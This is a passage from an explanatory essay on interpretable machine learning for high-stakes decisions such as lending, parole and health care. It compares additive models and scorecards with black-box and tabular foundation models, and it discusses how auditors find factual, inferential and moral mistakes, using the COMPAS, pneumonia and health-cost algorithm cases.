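Scorecards and trees both use sharp cut-offs. On the loan scorecard, someone who spends 41% of their income on repayments gets the same point as someone who spends 80%, and someone at 39% gets none. A generalised additive model replaces each such step with a curve:

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each x is a feature, each f is the curve for that feature, and β₀ is a constant. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026, *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*), and a scorecard is the one where every curve is a series of flat steps.

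The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. The program starts with a flat curve for each feature. It takes one feature, fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature add up to a single curve. Afterwards, the program looks for pairs of features that together explain some of the remaining error, and adds a term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each of a few pairs.

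To see why the bank refused someone, a caseworker reads the height of each curve at that person's values and adds up the heights. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls this breakdown exact because it is the calculation the model performs.

An additive model is easy to read with six curves but hard to read with 30 curves and ten feature pairs. Each pair needs a heatmap (a grid coloured by risk), so the effect of income, for example, may be spread over one curve and several heatmaps. Zapata Gonzalez also notes that these models become harder to interpret once features interact.

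The curves can also mislead. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models and found that equally accurate models could differ or contradict each other. For example, one might show a bump in risk at age 40 that another leaves out. Using fewer features didn't solve the problem, because such models could miss patterns in the data and treat small subgroups unfairly. Chang and colleagues preferred tree-based models, like the EBM, as the best balance between accuracy and using few features.

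Researchers usually call every EBM interpretable, whatever its size, but a large one would not count under the narrower definition used here. Much of the best evidence that interpretable models match black boxes in accuracy comes from EBMs, so the choice of definition affects what that evidence can show.

### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She mainly means structured data with meaningful features, such as the number of missed payments. With such data, she writes, complex methods often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules once the data is well prepared.

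One of Rudin's examples compares the COMPAS score with three rules, produced by a program called CORELS, that predict re-arrest from age, sex and number of previous offences. The rules had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Another is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, who worked on that entry, reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

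She also objects to the usual practice of comparing models by running each program once on a fixed dataset. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the programs differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate final models were simple ones. A bank could benefit in the same way if an analyst saw that missed payments seemed to lower the risk and traced this to a coding error. But Rudin's examples come largely from her own projects, so they show that a simple model can do as well as a complex one, but not how often it does.

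Her more general argument relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name to describe how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set as all the models whose error on the training data is below a certain limit. In symbols, if L is the error, f* the best model and ε the extra error that the organisation will tolerate, the set contains every model f for which

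L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

The argument is that when records are limited, many models usually fit them almost equally well. If these models are numerous and varied, some of them are probably close to a simple function. That function would then fit the records about as well, so it would be both accurate and readable.

This is a reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist. The argument works well for loans, because repayment depends partly on illness, divorce and redundancy, none of which are on the application form. Every model therefore has a large error that more complexity can't remove, and many different models come close to the best. The argument is weaker where the outcome follows precisely from a complicated combination of inputs, because then even a small simplification could add a lot of error.

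Rudin suspects that when very different kinds of model perform similarly, the Rashomon set is large, so an organisation can fit several and compare them. But even a large set may not include a card with four items, and if it does, a program may not find it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) takes a stronger position, recommending interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. It argues that because programs can now find the Rashomon set, there is often "no excuse" for continuing to use black boxes.

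A large set of equally good models also creates a problem for the bank, because two of them may disagree about the same applicant. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it can give the applicant grounds to challenge a refusal.

### Recent comparisons

When Rudin wrote, the main competitors to interpretable models for data in tables were neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. The last two combine many decision trees, and in boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Researchers have since developed tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance, mostly on millions of artificial tables. A bank can give such a network its records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and get a prediction without fitting its own model. The prediction is even harder to follow because it depends on both the network and the whole table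 of past borrowers.

Foundation models have improved quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark in June 2025, carefully tuned neural networks and boosted trees ranked highest. By September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported a foundation model in first place.

Many of these studies use a measure called AUC. In lending, this is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

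Some recent results support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with black boxes for identifying cardiovascular disease from health-survey answers. With one set of survey questions, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for the boosted-tree program CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant, and no alternative beat the EBM by that much. The EBM also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

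Results for lending are more mixed. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. The best was the foundation model TabPFN-3, with an average AUC of 0.764, followed by three other foundation models and then CatBoost at 0.750. TabPFN-3 would therefore correctly rank 14 more pairs of borrowers in every 1,000 than CatBoost.

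Logistic regression, the most readable method in the detailed comparisons, was often further behind. In a test on six large datasets where 15% of borrowers defaulted, it had an AUC of 0.716, against 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3. For every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it ranked 67 fewer correctly than TabPFN-3 did.

The gap was smaller when the data contained fewer records or fewer defaulters. In a separate test with only 750 records, logistic regression scored 0.673, CatBoost 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. When the researchers removed defaulters from the six large datasets until only one borrower in 400 defaulted, logistic regression overtook CatBoost, by 0.689 to 0.683, although TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. A small lender choosing between logistic regression and boosted trees may therefore lose very little accuracy by choosing logistic regression, the more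 readable model.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, but a bank that refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 20% also needs those predictions to be accurate. On average, logistic regression's predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 points. TabPFN-3's probabilities were still more accurate by an overall measure of error, and a bank can correct a consistent bias afterwards. But a bank that used the uncorrected probabilities would lend to some people whose true risk was above the threshold.

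TabArena covers a wider range of problems. Of its 51 datasets, 38 involve classification, such as predicting whether someone will default, and 13 involve regression, which means predicting an amount. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 99 methods, including the paper's own foundation model. The table shows five of them. Elo ratings work as in chess, so a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets out of eleven. The last two columns show how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's, on average. Except for TabAbax's, the classification figures are calculated from the overall and regression averages in the paper.

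| Method | Elo rating | Best method's advantage, classification | Best method's advantage, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 949 | 33.1% | 38.8% |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| EBM | 1,220 | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| CatBoost | 1,389 | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| TabAbax | 1,676 | 13.8% | 3.3% |

*The first four methods are tuned versions, whose settings the benchmark adjusted to each dataset.*

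The EBM did better overall than a random forest, which few people would call readable. It also rated slightly higher than the popular boosted-tree program XGBoost with its standard settings (1,209). So an organisation that would otherwise use one of these has little reason to expect an EBM to be less accurate. But the ratings imply that the EBM would do worse than CatBoost on nearly three datasets in four, and worse than TabAbax on more than nine in ten.

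A model can lose often but only by a little. From the averages in the table, CatBoost's error was very roughly 4% lower than the EBM's for classification and 7% lower for regression, while TabAbax's was about 10% and 14% lower. If we measure error as the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, a 10% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.750 to 0.775. That gain is larger than TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost on the loan data, and far larger than the differences in the cardiovascular study.

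These results contradict any general claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy. They are compatible with Rudin's more careful claim that there is no *necessary* trade-off, because an average over 51 datasets includes some where the EBM did about as well as anything else. Interactions between features are one likely reason the results differ between datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models perform worse where the outcome depends mainly on many features acting together, since separate curves can't represent this.

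### What the shortest models cost

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Billa and colleagues tested whole-number scorecards, the models that a board could most easily read. Their large comparisons provide little evidence about how accurate such scorecards are, because the accuracy of an EBM with dozens of curves is a poor guide to that of a four-item scorecard.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting an amount, EBMs and a method that searches for short equations performed best, and linear models performed worst. For predicting which of two outcomes would occur, EBMs had a slight advantage, but most of the other methods, including small trees and logistic regression, performed too similarly to rank clearly. An organisation that wants a yes-or-no prediction may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a small tree over an EBM. It should still check,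 because the best method varied between datasets and the researchers could not predict which it would be.

*FasterRisk* found that converting a good short model into a scorecard with whole-number points leaves its accuracy approximately unchanged. Leaving out useful features to keep the scorecard short can reduce accuracy more, by an amount that depends on the data. A scorecard won't necessarily be less accurate than the logistic regression in the study by Baesens and colleagues, because its points change in steps, which can capture patterns that a straight line misses, such as a risk that rises sharply above a certain level of debt.

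A comparison can also exaggerate how much accuracy interpretable models lose by using a weak one. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes results for a well-known set of 1,000 credit applications, on which a single decision tree had an AUC of 0.738 and a random forest had 0.851. The comparison leaves out additive models and scorecards, and a decision tree is often a poor choice for so few records. The foundation model TabPFN v2 had an AUC of only 0.810 on the same data, although it had the best average across the study's datasets, so one small dataset is not enough to decide which kind of model to use.

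Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to understand. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one whose prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. It performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A bank could use it to show an applicant which earlier borrowers counted most in her assessment. However, a neural network still calculates how similar she is to each of them, so she could check the averaging but not the weights.

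### Images and text

The case for simple models is much weaker when the input is images, audio or text. Each column in a bank's table, such as income or missed payments, already means something because somebody chose to record it. In a photograph, the useful patterns involve thousands of pixels at once. An image model first has to work out which features matter, and deep neural networks do this much better than any short formula.

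Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage here, but thinks designers can still make them more interpretable. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities to choose a species. It was about as accurate as the black-box networks the researchers derived it from. The network is still only partly readable, because a birdwatcher can see which parts it compared and reject a silly match, but can't follow how it calculated that two throats were alike.

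An employer that screens job applications has both tabular data and free text. Staff can record years of experience and qualifications in columns and use a scorecard, although this discards anything else the covering letter might have shown. A language model could fill in the columns faster, but then nobody could fully follow how it turned the letter into numbers.

### Measuring the cost before choosing

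The loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model varies so much that an organisation has to measure it on its own data. Managers are likely to insist on this anyway. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable. They regarded a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was.

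Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The recent benchmarks make the milder rule more attractive, because it applies whichever model is more accurate. The required comparison would also make it harder for a vendor to claim an advantage that nobody has measured.

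For a fair comparison, the analysts should spend as much effort on the interpretable models as on the black box, and test all of them on recent borrowers whose records they did not use for fitting. The bank should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, as in the cardiovascular study. A gain of 0.014 in AUC could be worth a lot of money to a lender with millions of customers, but a credit union with 800 loans might not be able to distinguish it from chance.

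## How does an interpretable model help an auditor find mistakes of fact and inference?

Suppose the applicant who scored 2 on the loan scorecard insists that she has never missed a payment. An auditor can check her file and the scorecard for mistakes. The auditor must then work out whether any mistake changed the decision, because many mistakes do not.

### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues would judge the refusal by their two standards, normative and epistemic correctness. Suppose the applicant is right about her payments, the scorecard's probabilities are accurate, and she would in fact repay the loan:

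| Decision | What determines it | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | What would really happen | Lend, because she would repay |
| Epistemically correct | Her true details, the true probability and the bank's threshold | Lend, because her risk is 4.7% |
| Actual | The details on file, the scorecard's estimate and the threshold | Refuse, because her estimated risk is 26.9% |

The refusal is normatively incorrect, which doesn't mean it is morally wrong. But nobody can know in advance whether she will repay, so the auditor can't compare the refusal with the normatively correct decision. The refusal can differ from the epistemically correct decision only if the details on file are wrong or the scorecard's estimate is wrong, and the auditor can look for either error.

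A mistake in the file does not always make the decision wrong. If she did miss the payment but her account is four years old rather than eight, her correct score is 3 and the bank should still refuse her.

### Checking the file and redoing the sum

The auditor starts by comparing the four entries on the scorecard with the original records, and might find that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Anyone who can add can confirm that, without the missed payment, the applicant's score falls from 2 to 0 and her risk of default falls from 26.9% to 4.7%. This is well below the bank's limit of 20%, so the bank should reverse the refusal.

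A short scorecard also gives staff fewer chances to make mistakes. Rudin supposes that people mistype 1% of their answers on the questionnaire behind the COMPAS risk score. Because it has 130 answers, about 73% of completed questionnaires would contain at least one error. At the same error rate, only 4% of loan scorecards would contain one, since each has four items.

equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of the 137 questions identify people's needs and are not used in the risk score. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and two co-authors accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of them. At the same error rate, about 23% of those scores would still use at least one wrong answer.

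Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) describes how Glenn Rodríguez had to investigate such an error without seeing the formula. Rodríguez had been in prison in New York since he was 16 for his part in a fatal armed robbery. In July 2016, the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had not broken a prison rule for ten years, but an evaluator had answered yes to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

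Rodríguez could show that the answer was wrong, but not that it affected his score, because the company kept the weights secret. So he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1, on a ten-point scale, after staff changed his answer to that question from yes to no. Rodríguez got this evidence only because he had been in prison long enough to know people who would share their results. With a published points table, he could have just subtracted the points for question 19.

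A points table might also have led an auditor to challenge question 19 itself. The question asked for an evaluator's opinion of a prisoner's disciplinary record, which COMPAS already took into account. It is hard to see why that opinion should count for so much when the official record was clean.

Rodríguez could prove the error, but the prison never corrected it, even though a rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should change. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score and won parole anyway. According to Wexler, the board didn't know how the company calculated the score either. The company says every agency using its tools has full access to the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not. If the prison had access, its staff could have tested Rodríguez's complaint in minutes.

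Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, show how hard it is for outsiders to check a secret calculation. The company behind the score gave practitioners a guide with an equation in which the score falls in a straight line as age rises. The researchers plotted defendants' scores against their ages, using data from Broward County, Florida. If the equation were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would form a straight line, but they formed a curve. The company later replied that the equation was only an informal description.

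The researchers also found people with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores. They could not tell whether these scores came from data errors, miscalculation, or the formula working as intended. An auditor with the formula could recalculate each score to check for miscalculation.

### Comparing the weights with expert knowledge

Once the file and the sum are correct, the auditor can examine the scorecard. An experienced loan officer can say whether each item should raise or lower the risk, and roughly by how much. The best-known example of a mistake found this way comes from medicine.

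*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

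The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to treat at home, it would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk of death.

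The researchers decided against the neural networks, which had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, the networks might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see and change that weight.

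Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended investigating before changing the model. The additive model was slightly more accurate than a random forest (AUC 0.857 versus 0.846). It had 56 terms, too many for most people to take in at once, but a doctor could check them one graph at a time.

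The asthma pattern exposes a gap in the definitions that Freiesleben and colleagues use, which take the target variable as given. The low estimate for asthmatics was correct if the target is death under the usual care, but wrong as an estimate of what would happen without that care, which is what the hospital needed to know. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said that the unrepaired model was a good one for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An auditor therefore has to know what a prediction will be used for before calling a weight a mistake.

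A bank could make the same mistake. If its staff always call customers who miss a payment and arrange easier terms, those customers may rarely default. The bank could then train a model on their records, conclude from it that missed payments are harmless, and stop making the calls.

### Looking for jumps and gaps

Sudden changes in predicted risk are also worth checking, such as the jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can affect people's health insurance and how soon they seek care. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an accident of the data. Caruana later warned that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human behaviour or policy.

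The graph for heart rate showed high risk for very slow and very fast heartbeats, but no difference in risk between rates from 40 to 120. The researchers checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently considered all these rates normal and entered them as 0. Someone who saw only the model's predictions would have had little reason to look for this.

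The loan score also jumps at each cut-off, so the auditor should ask where each cut-off came from. If default rates fall steadily with time in the job, the one-year cut-off is only a convenience, and the bank should be cautious about refusing people who just miss it.

### Testing on new borrowers

An auditor can't find every mistake by reading the model. Suppose it adds two points for a missed payment when it should add one. Few readers would object, because a missed payment should add points and two isn't absurdly large. But if the applicant really did miss a payment, the extra point would lose her the loan.

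To find such errors, the auditor tests the scorecard on borrowers whose records were not used to build it. Applicants with a missed payment get a loan only if they have an old account and neither of the other risk factors. These borrowers score 1, so about 119 in 1,000 should default. If only 47 do, which is the rate expected for a score of 0, the scorecard probably adds too many points for a missed payment or subtracts too few for an old account.

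The bank can't run this test on people who scored 2 or more, because it refuses them and never finds out whether they would have repaid. It could get results for this group only by lending to a few of them as an experiment. Otherwise, the scorecard's errors about them, including any that led to wrongful refusals, could persist for years.

### Comparing equally good models

Many different scorecards may pass these tests. Suppose another card omits the item for a new job but is otherwise the same, and predicts default equally well. If the applicant did miss a payment, she scores 2 − 1 = 1 on this card and gets the loan. The two cards give different decisions for only two of the 16 possible combinations of items, including hers.

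This is predictive multiplicity, and it gives her some evidence that the refusal was an epistemic error. Imagine that the bank could have ended up with any of 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would lend. Only one of these decisions can be epistemically correct. If it is to lend, 70 models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, Freiesleben and colleagues show that

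probability of error ≥ min(share of models that lend, share that refuse)

This assumes that her details are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. Models count as equally good only if they predict about equally well and come from the same selection process, so that they reflect the same background knowledge. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw these models at random, without regard to the applicant's details. Otherwise it could choose models that agree with its decision.

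The models can all agree and still be wrong. If all 100 would refuse her, the formula gives only a lower bound of zero on the probability of error. In the pneumonia project, very different methods produced the same misleading asthma pattern because they all learned from the same records.

Interpretable models make disagreements easier to resolve. An auditor comparing the two scorecards can see that the decision depends on whether time in a job should count, and can look for more evidence on that question. If two black boxes gave different results, the auditor might not know why.

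### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify, by the organisation's own standards, reversing a decision: incorrect details, predictive multiplicity, and relevant facts that the model left out. They argue that common post-hoc explanations are not sufficient grounds for a reversal.

An applicant has the strongest case against a refusal when the bank used incorrect details about her. If she proves that she never missed a payment, and the corrected score is below the limit, the bank can defend its refusal only by questioning its own model. She can calculate the corrected score herself from a published scorecard, whereas with a black box she would need the bank to let her rerun the model with the correct details, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

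Predictive multiplicity is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which model is right. If 48 of 100 models would approve her loan, the refusal is close to arbitrary and the bank would struggle to defend it, but if only three would, she has little reason to complain. Even a 50–50 split might justify a fresh review rather than an automatic loan.

The applicant may also have relevant information that the model did not use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. In their example, a student accused of cheating produces drafts and a version history to show that she wrote the essay herself. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. But the bank has no formula for the new evidence, so the applicant has to argue that it changes her risk enough to alter the decision.

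A scorecard at least shows how strong the applicant's evidence must be. If her file is accurate, her risk of default is 26.9%, or odds of 0.37 to 1. The bank's limit of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 to 1, so her evidence has to reduce the odds by about a third. If she can show that her new job is a promotion within the same company, she can argue that the point for a new job shouldn't apply, which would bring her score down to 1.

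It is hard to know how much an extra fact should change a black box's result, or whether the model already includes that fact. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. She suspects that many judges don't know this.

### What an auditor can miss

A readable weight doesn't necessarily reflect a cause, as Lipton's flu-risk example showed. Zapata Gonzalez explains why this makes it risky to use a predictive model to predict an action's effects. If changing one feature also changes another, adjusting only the first in the model gives the wrong answer.

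Suppose a bank refinances a customer's debts so that her repayments fall below 40% of her income. The scorecard takes off one point, but she may be no more likely to repay than before. Refinancing may also close her oldest account, which would add the point back.

Experts can also be wrong about what is plausible. People expect higher incomes to make borrowers safer, but Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes may go with irregular earnings from self-employment. An auditor who removed this pattern from a model would make the model worse. A surprising weight is therefore a reason to investigate, as Caruana and colleagues proposed for lung disease and chest pain.

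Errors in the records themselves are harder to detect. According to *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), datasets from pretrial risk assessments can contain many measurement biases and errors. If a bank's old records list some late payers as defaulters, the program will choose points that predict this mistaken outcome. The scorecard may look sensible, and it will pass tests on other records with the same fault. To find the problem, the auditor would have to check what happened with individual loans.

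Even an easily found mistake does harm if nobody looks for it. Rudin and colleagues mention a transparent scoring system that relied on incorrect data, which led to the release of a dangerous person who committed a murder while on bail.

### Is a good track record enough?

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the "iron rule" of machine learning is to select only models that perform well on data held back from training. Someone who trusts this rule might think auditors should spend less time reading models and more time testing them. Readers rely on intuition, which is often wrong, and they overlook moderate errors, such as an extra point for a missed payment. A test on thousands of borrowers can detect these errors whether or not anyone understands the model. If a black box makes fewer mistakes in such tests, choosing a readable model instead could lead to more wrong decisions.

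The pneumonia project is the best evidence against this argument. Caruana points out that the model scored better on the test data by predicting that asthmatics were at low risk, because the asthmatics in that data, like those in the training data, had received intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would have strengthened the misleading pattern. Testing would have exposed the mistake only if researchers had changed patients' care, which Caruana and colleagues say is usually unethical.

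Rudin describes a similar problem with a neural network that analysed X-rays. It had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such a model can do well in tests at hospitals that use their machines in the same way, then become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

A track record is also an average over many people, so it can't show that the details in a particular file are correct. Even if COMPAS had predicted prison misconduct very accurately, Rodríguez's score would still have relied on a wrong answer to question 19.

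Testing is better for checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate for people like those in the test data. Reading the model is more useful when the test data share the faults of the training data, or when the organisation will use the predictions to change how it treats people. But reading works only if the reader knows the subject. A hospital administrator might accept the asthma rule, which a doctor would question immediately.

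## How does an interpretable model help an auditor find moral mistakes?

Suppose the auditor has checked the refused applicant's file, redone the sum and tested the scorecard on new borrowers, and found nothing wrong. The applicant did miss a payment and start her job six months ago, and about 27% of people like her default. The bank has made no epistemic error, but the refusal also depends on choices that the data could not settle. Somebody decided that the model should predict default, that time in a job should count, and that 20% was the highest acceptable risk. Somebody also decided, or never considered, whether it matters if the wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group.

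The auditor can see two of these choices, the inputs and the threshold, by reading the scorecard and its table of decisions. The target variable usually appears only in the documentation. The spread of errors depends on who applies, so it doesn't appear in the model.

### The target variable

Organisations often can't directly measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something they can measure. Huang and Grote (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that what the model predicts can diverge from what the organisation cares about, with harmful results. The best-known example comes from US health care.

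Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. It linked the 2013–2015 scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

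Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

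The algorithm did not use race. It was built to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients' care cost $5,147 and White patients' care cost $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

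The researchers found this fault only by comparing the scores with patients' health, which revealed the disparity. Even if the algorithm had been a short points table, a reader would probably have seen nothing odd, because points for a hospital stay or a diabetes diagnosis look sensible whether the table predicts cost or illness. The researchers could explain the disparity because they knew the target variable was cost, and a board member who knew this could have asked why a programme for sick people selected patients by predicted cost.

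The hospital could reasonably have defended predicting cost, because the programme was partly meant to save money and predicting cost was standard in the industry. To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
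|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' reviews did not make up the difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

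The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and learning method the same but tried a target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Weights sometimes give a clue that the target is wrong. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening helped to predict strokes. None of these is relevant to strokes, but all are common among people who use health services a lot. A doctor who saw them in a points table might suspect that the model was partly predicting who gets a diagnosis. Similarly, if a lender trained a scorecard to predict profit, a missed payment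 might count in the applicant's favour because late fees bring in money, and most readers would notice this.

### The permitted inputs

Suppose the applicant started her job six months ago, after spending two years caring for her father. The scorecard adds a point for a new job, so she gets the same point as someone who was fired from their last one. Without that point, she would get the loan.

Time in a job may well help to predict default, but whether the bank should hold time spent caring for a relative against someone is a moral question. A director with no statistical training can raise it after reading the model's four lines. If the model were a black box with hundreds of inputs, the director might not learn that time in a job counted, and the model could partly reconstruct it from other details, such as gaps in salary payments.

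Without the item, the card would show a risk of 11.9%, but the bank's records suggest that about 27% of people with her four answers default. By removing the item, the bank would be choosing to accept that extra risk. If it built a new card without the item, the learning program might also change the points for the other items.

The bank could instead add an item that distinguishes carers from other people in new jobs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) give a mathematical reason to consider this in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. In their model, a simple rule puts people who differ into the same cell and gives them all its average score. They assume that an applicant's true quality depends on their features and not on their group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high quality. They prove that for every such rule, a more complex one selects better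 applicants and more people from the disadvantaged group.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate. Suppose applicants from poorly funded schools write fewer strong admissions essays, and a college stops reading the essays. Applicants from those schools who write well can no longer show it. The college can also now predict more accurately by marking down everyone from those schools, which would not have helped when it read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race to guess who had a record.

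This is a serious objection to very short scorecards, but it isn't an argument for any particular black box, because the proof shows only that a better complex rule exists. The proof works by separating people who are better than their cell's average from the rest of the cell, which suggests that an auditor should look for such groups. If carers repay more reliably than other people in new jobs, and most carers are women, adding a fifth item that identifies carers would make the scorecard more accurate and lead the bank to accept more women. An auditor can find such a group more easily when there are only 16 cells to think about.

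Adding inputs can do harm, however, when the target variable is a poor substitute for what the organisation cares about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of predicting arrests in order to estimate crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because the police there catch a larger share of them. But he is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighbourhood as an input will rate him as the greater risk. The paper shows that leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is correlated with the target in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

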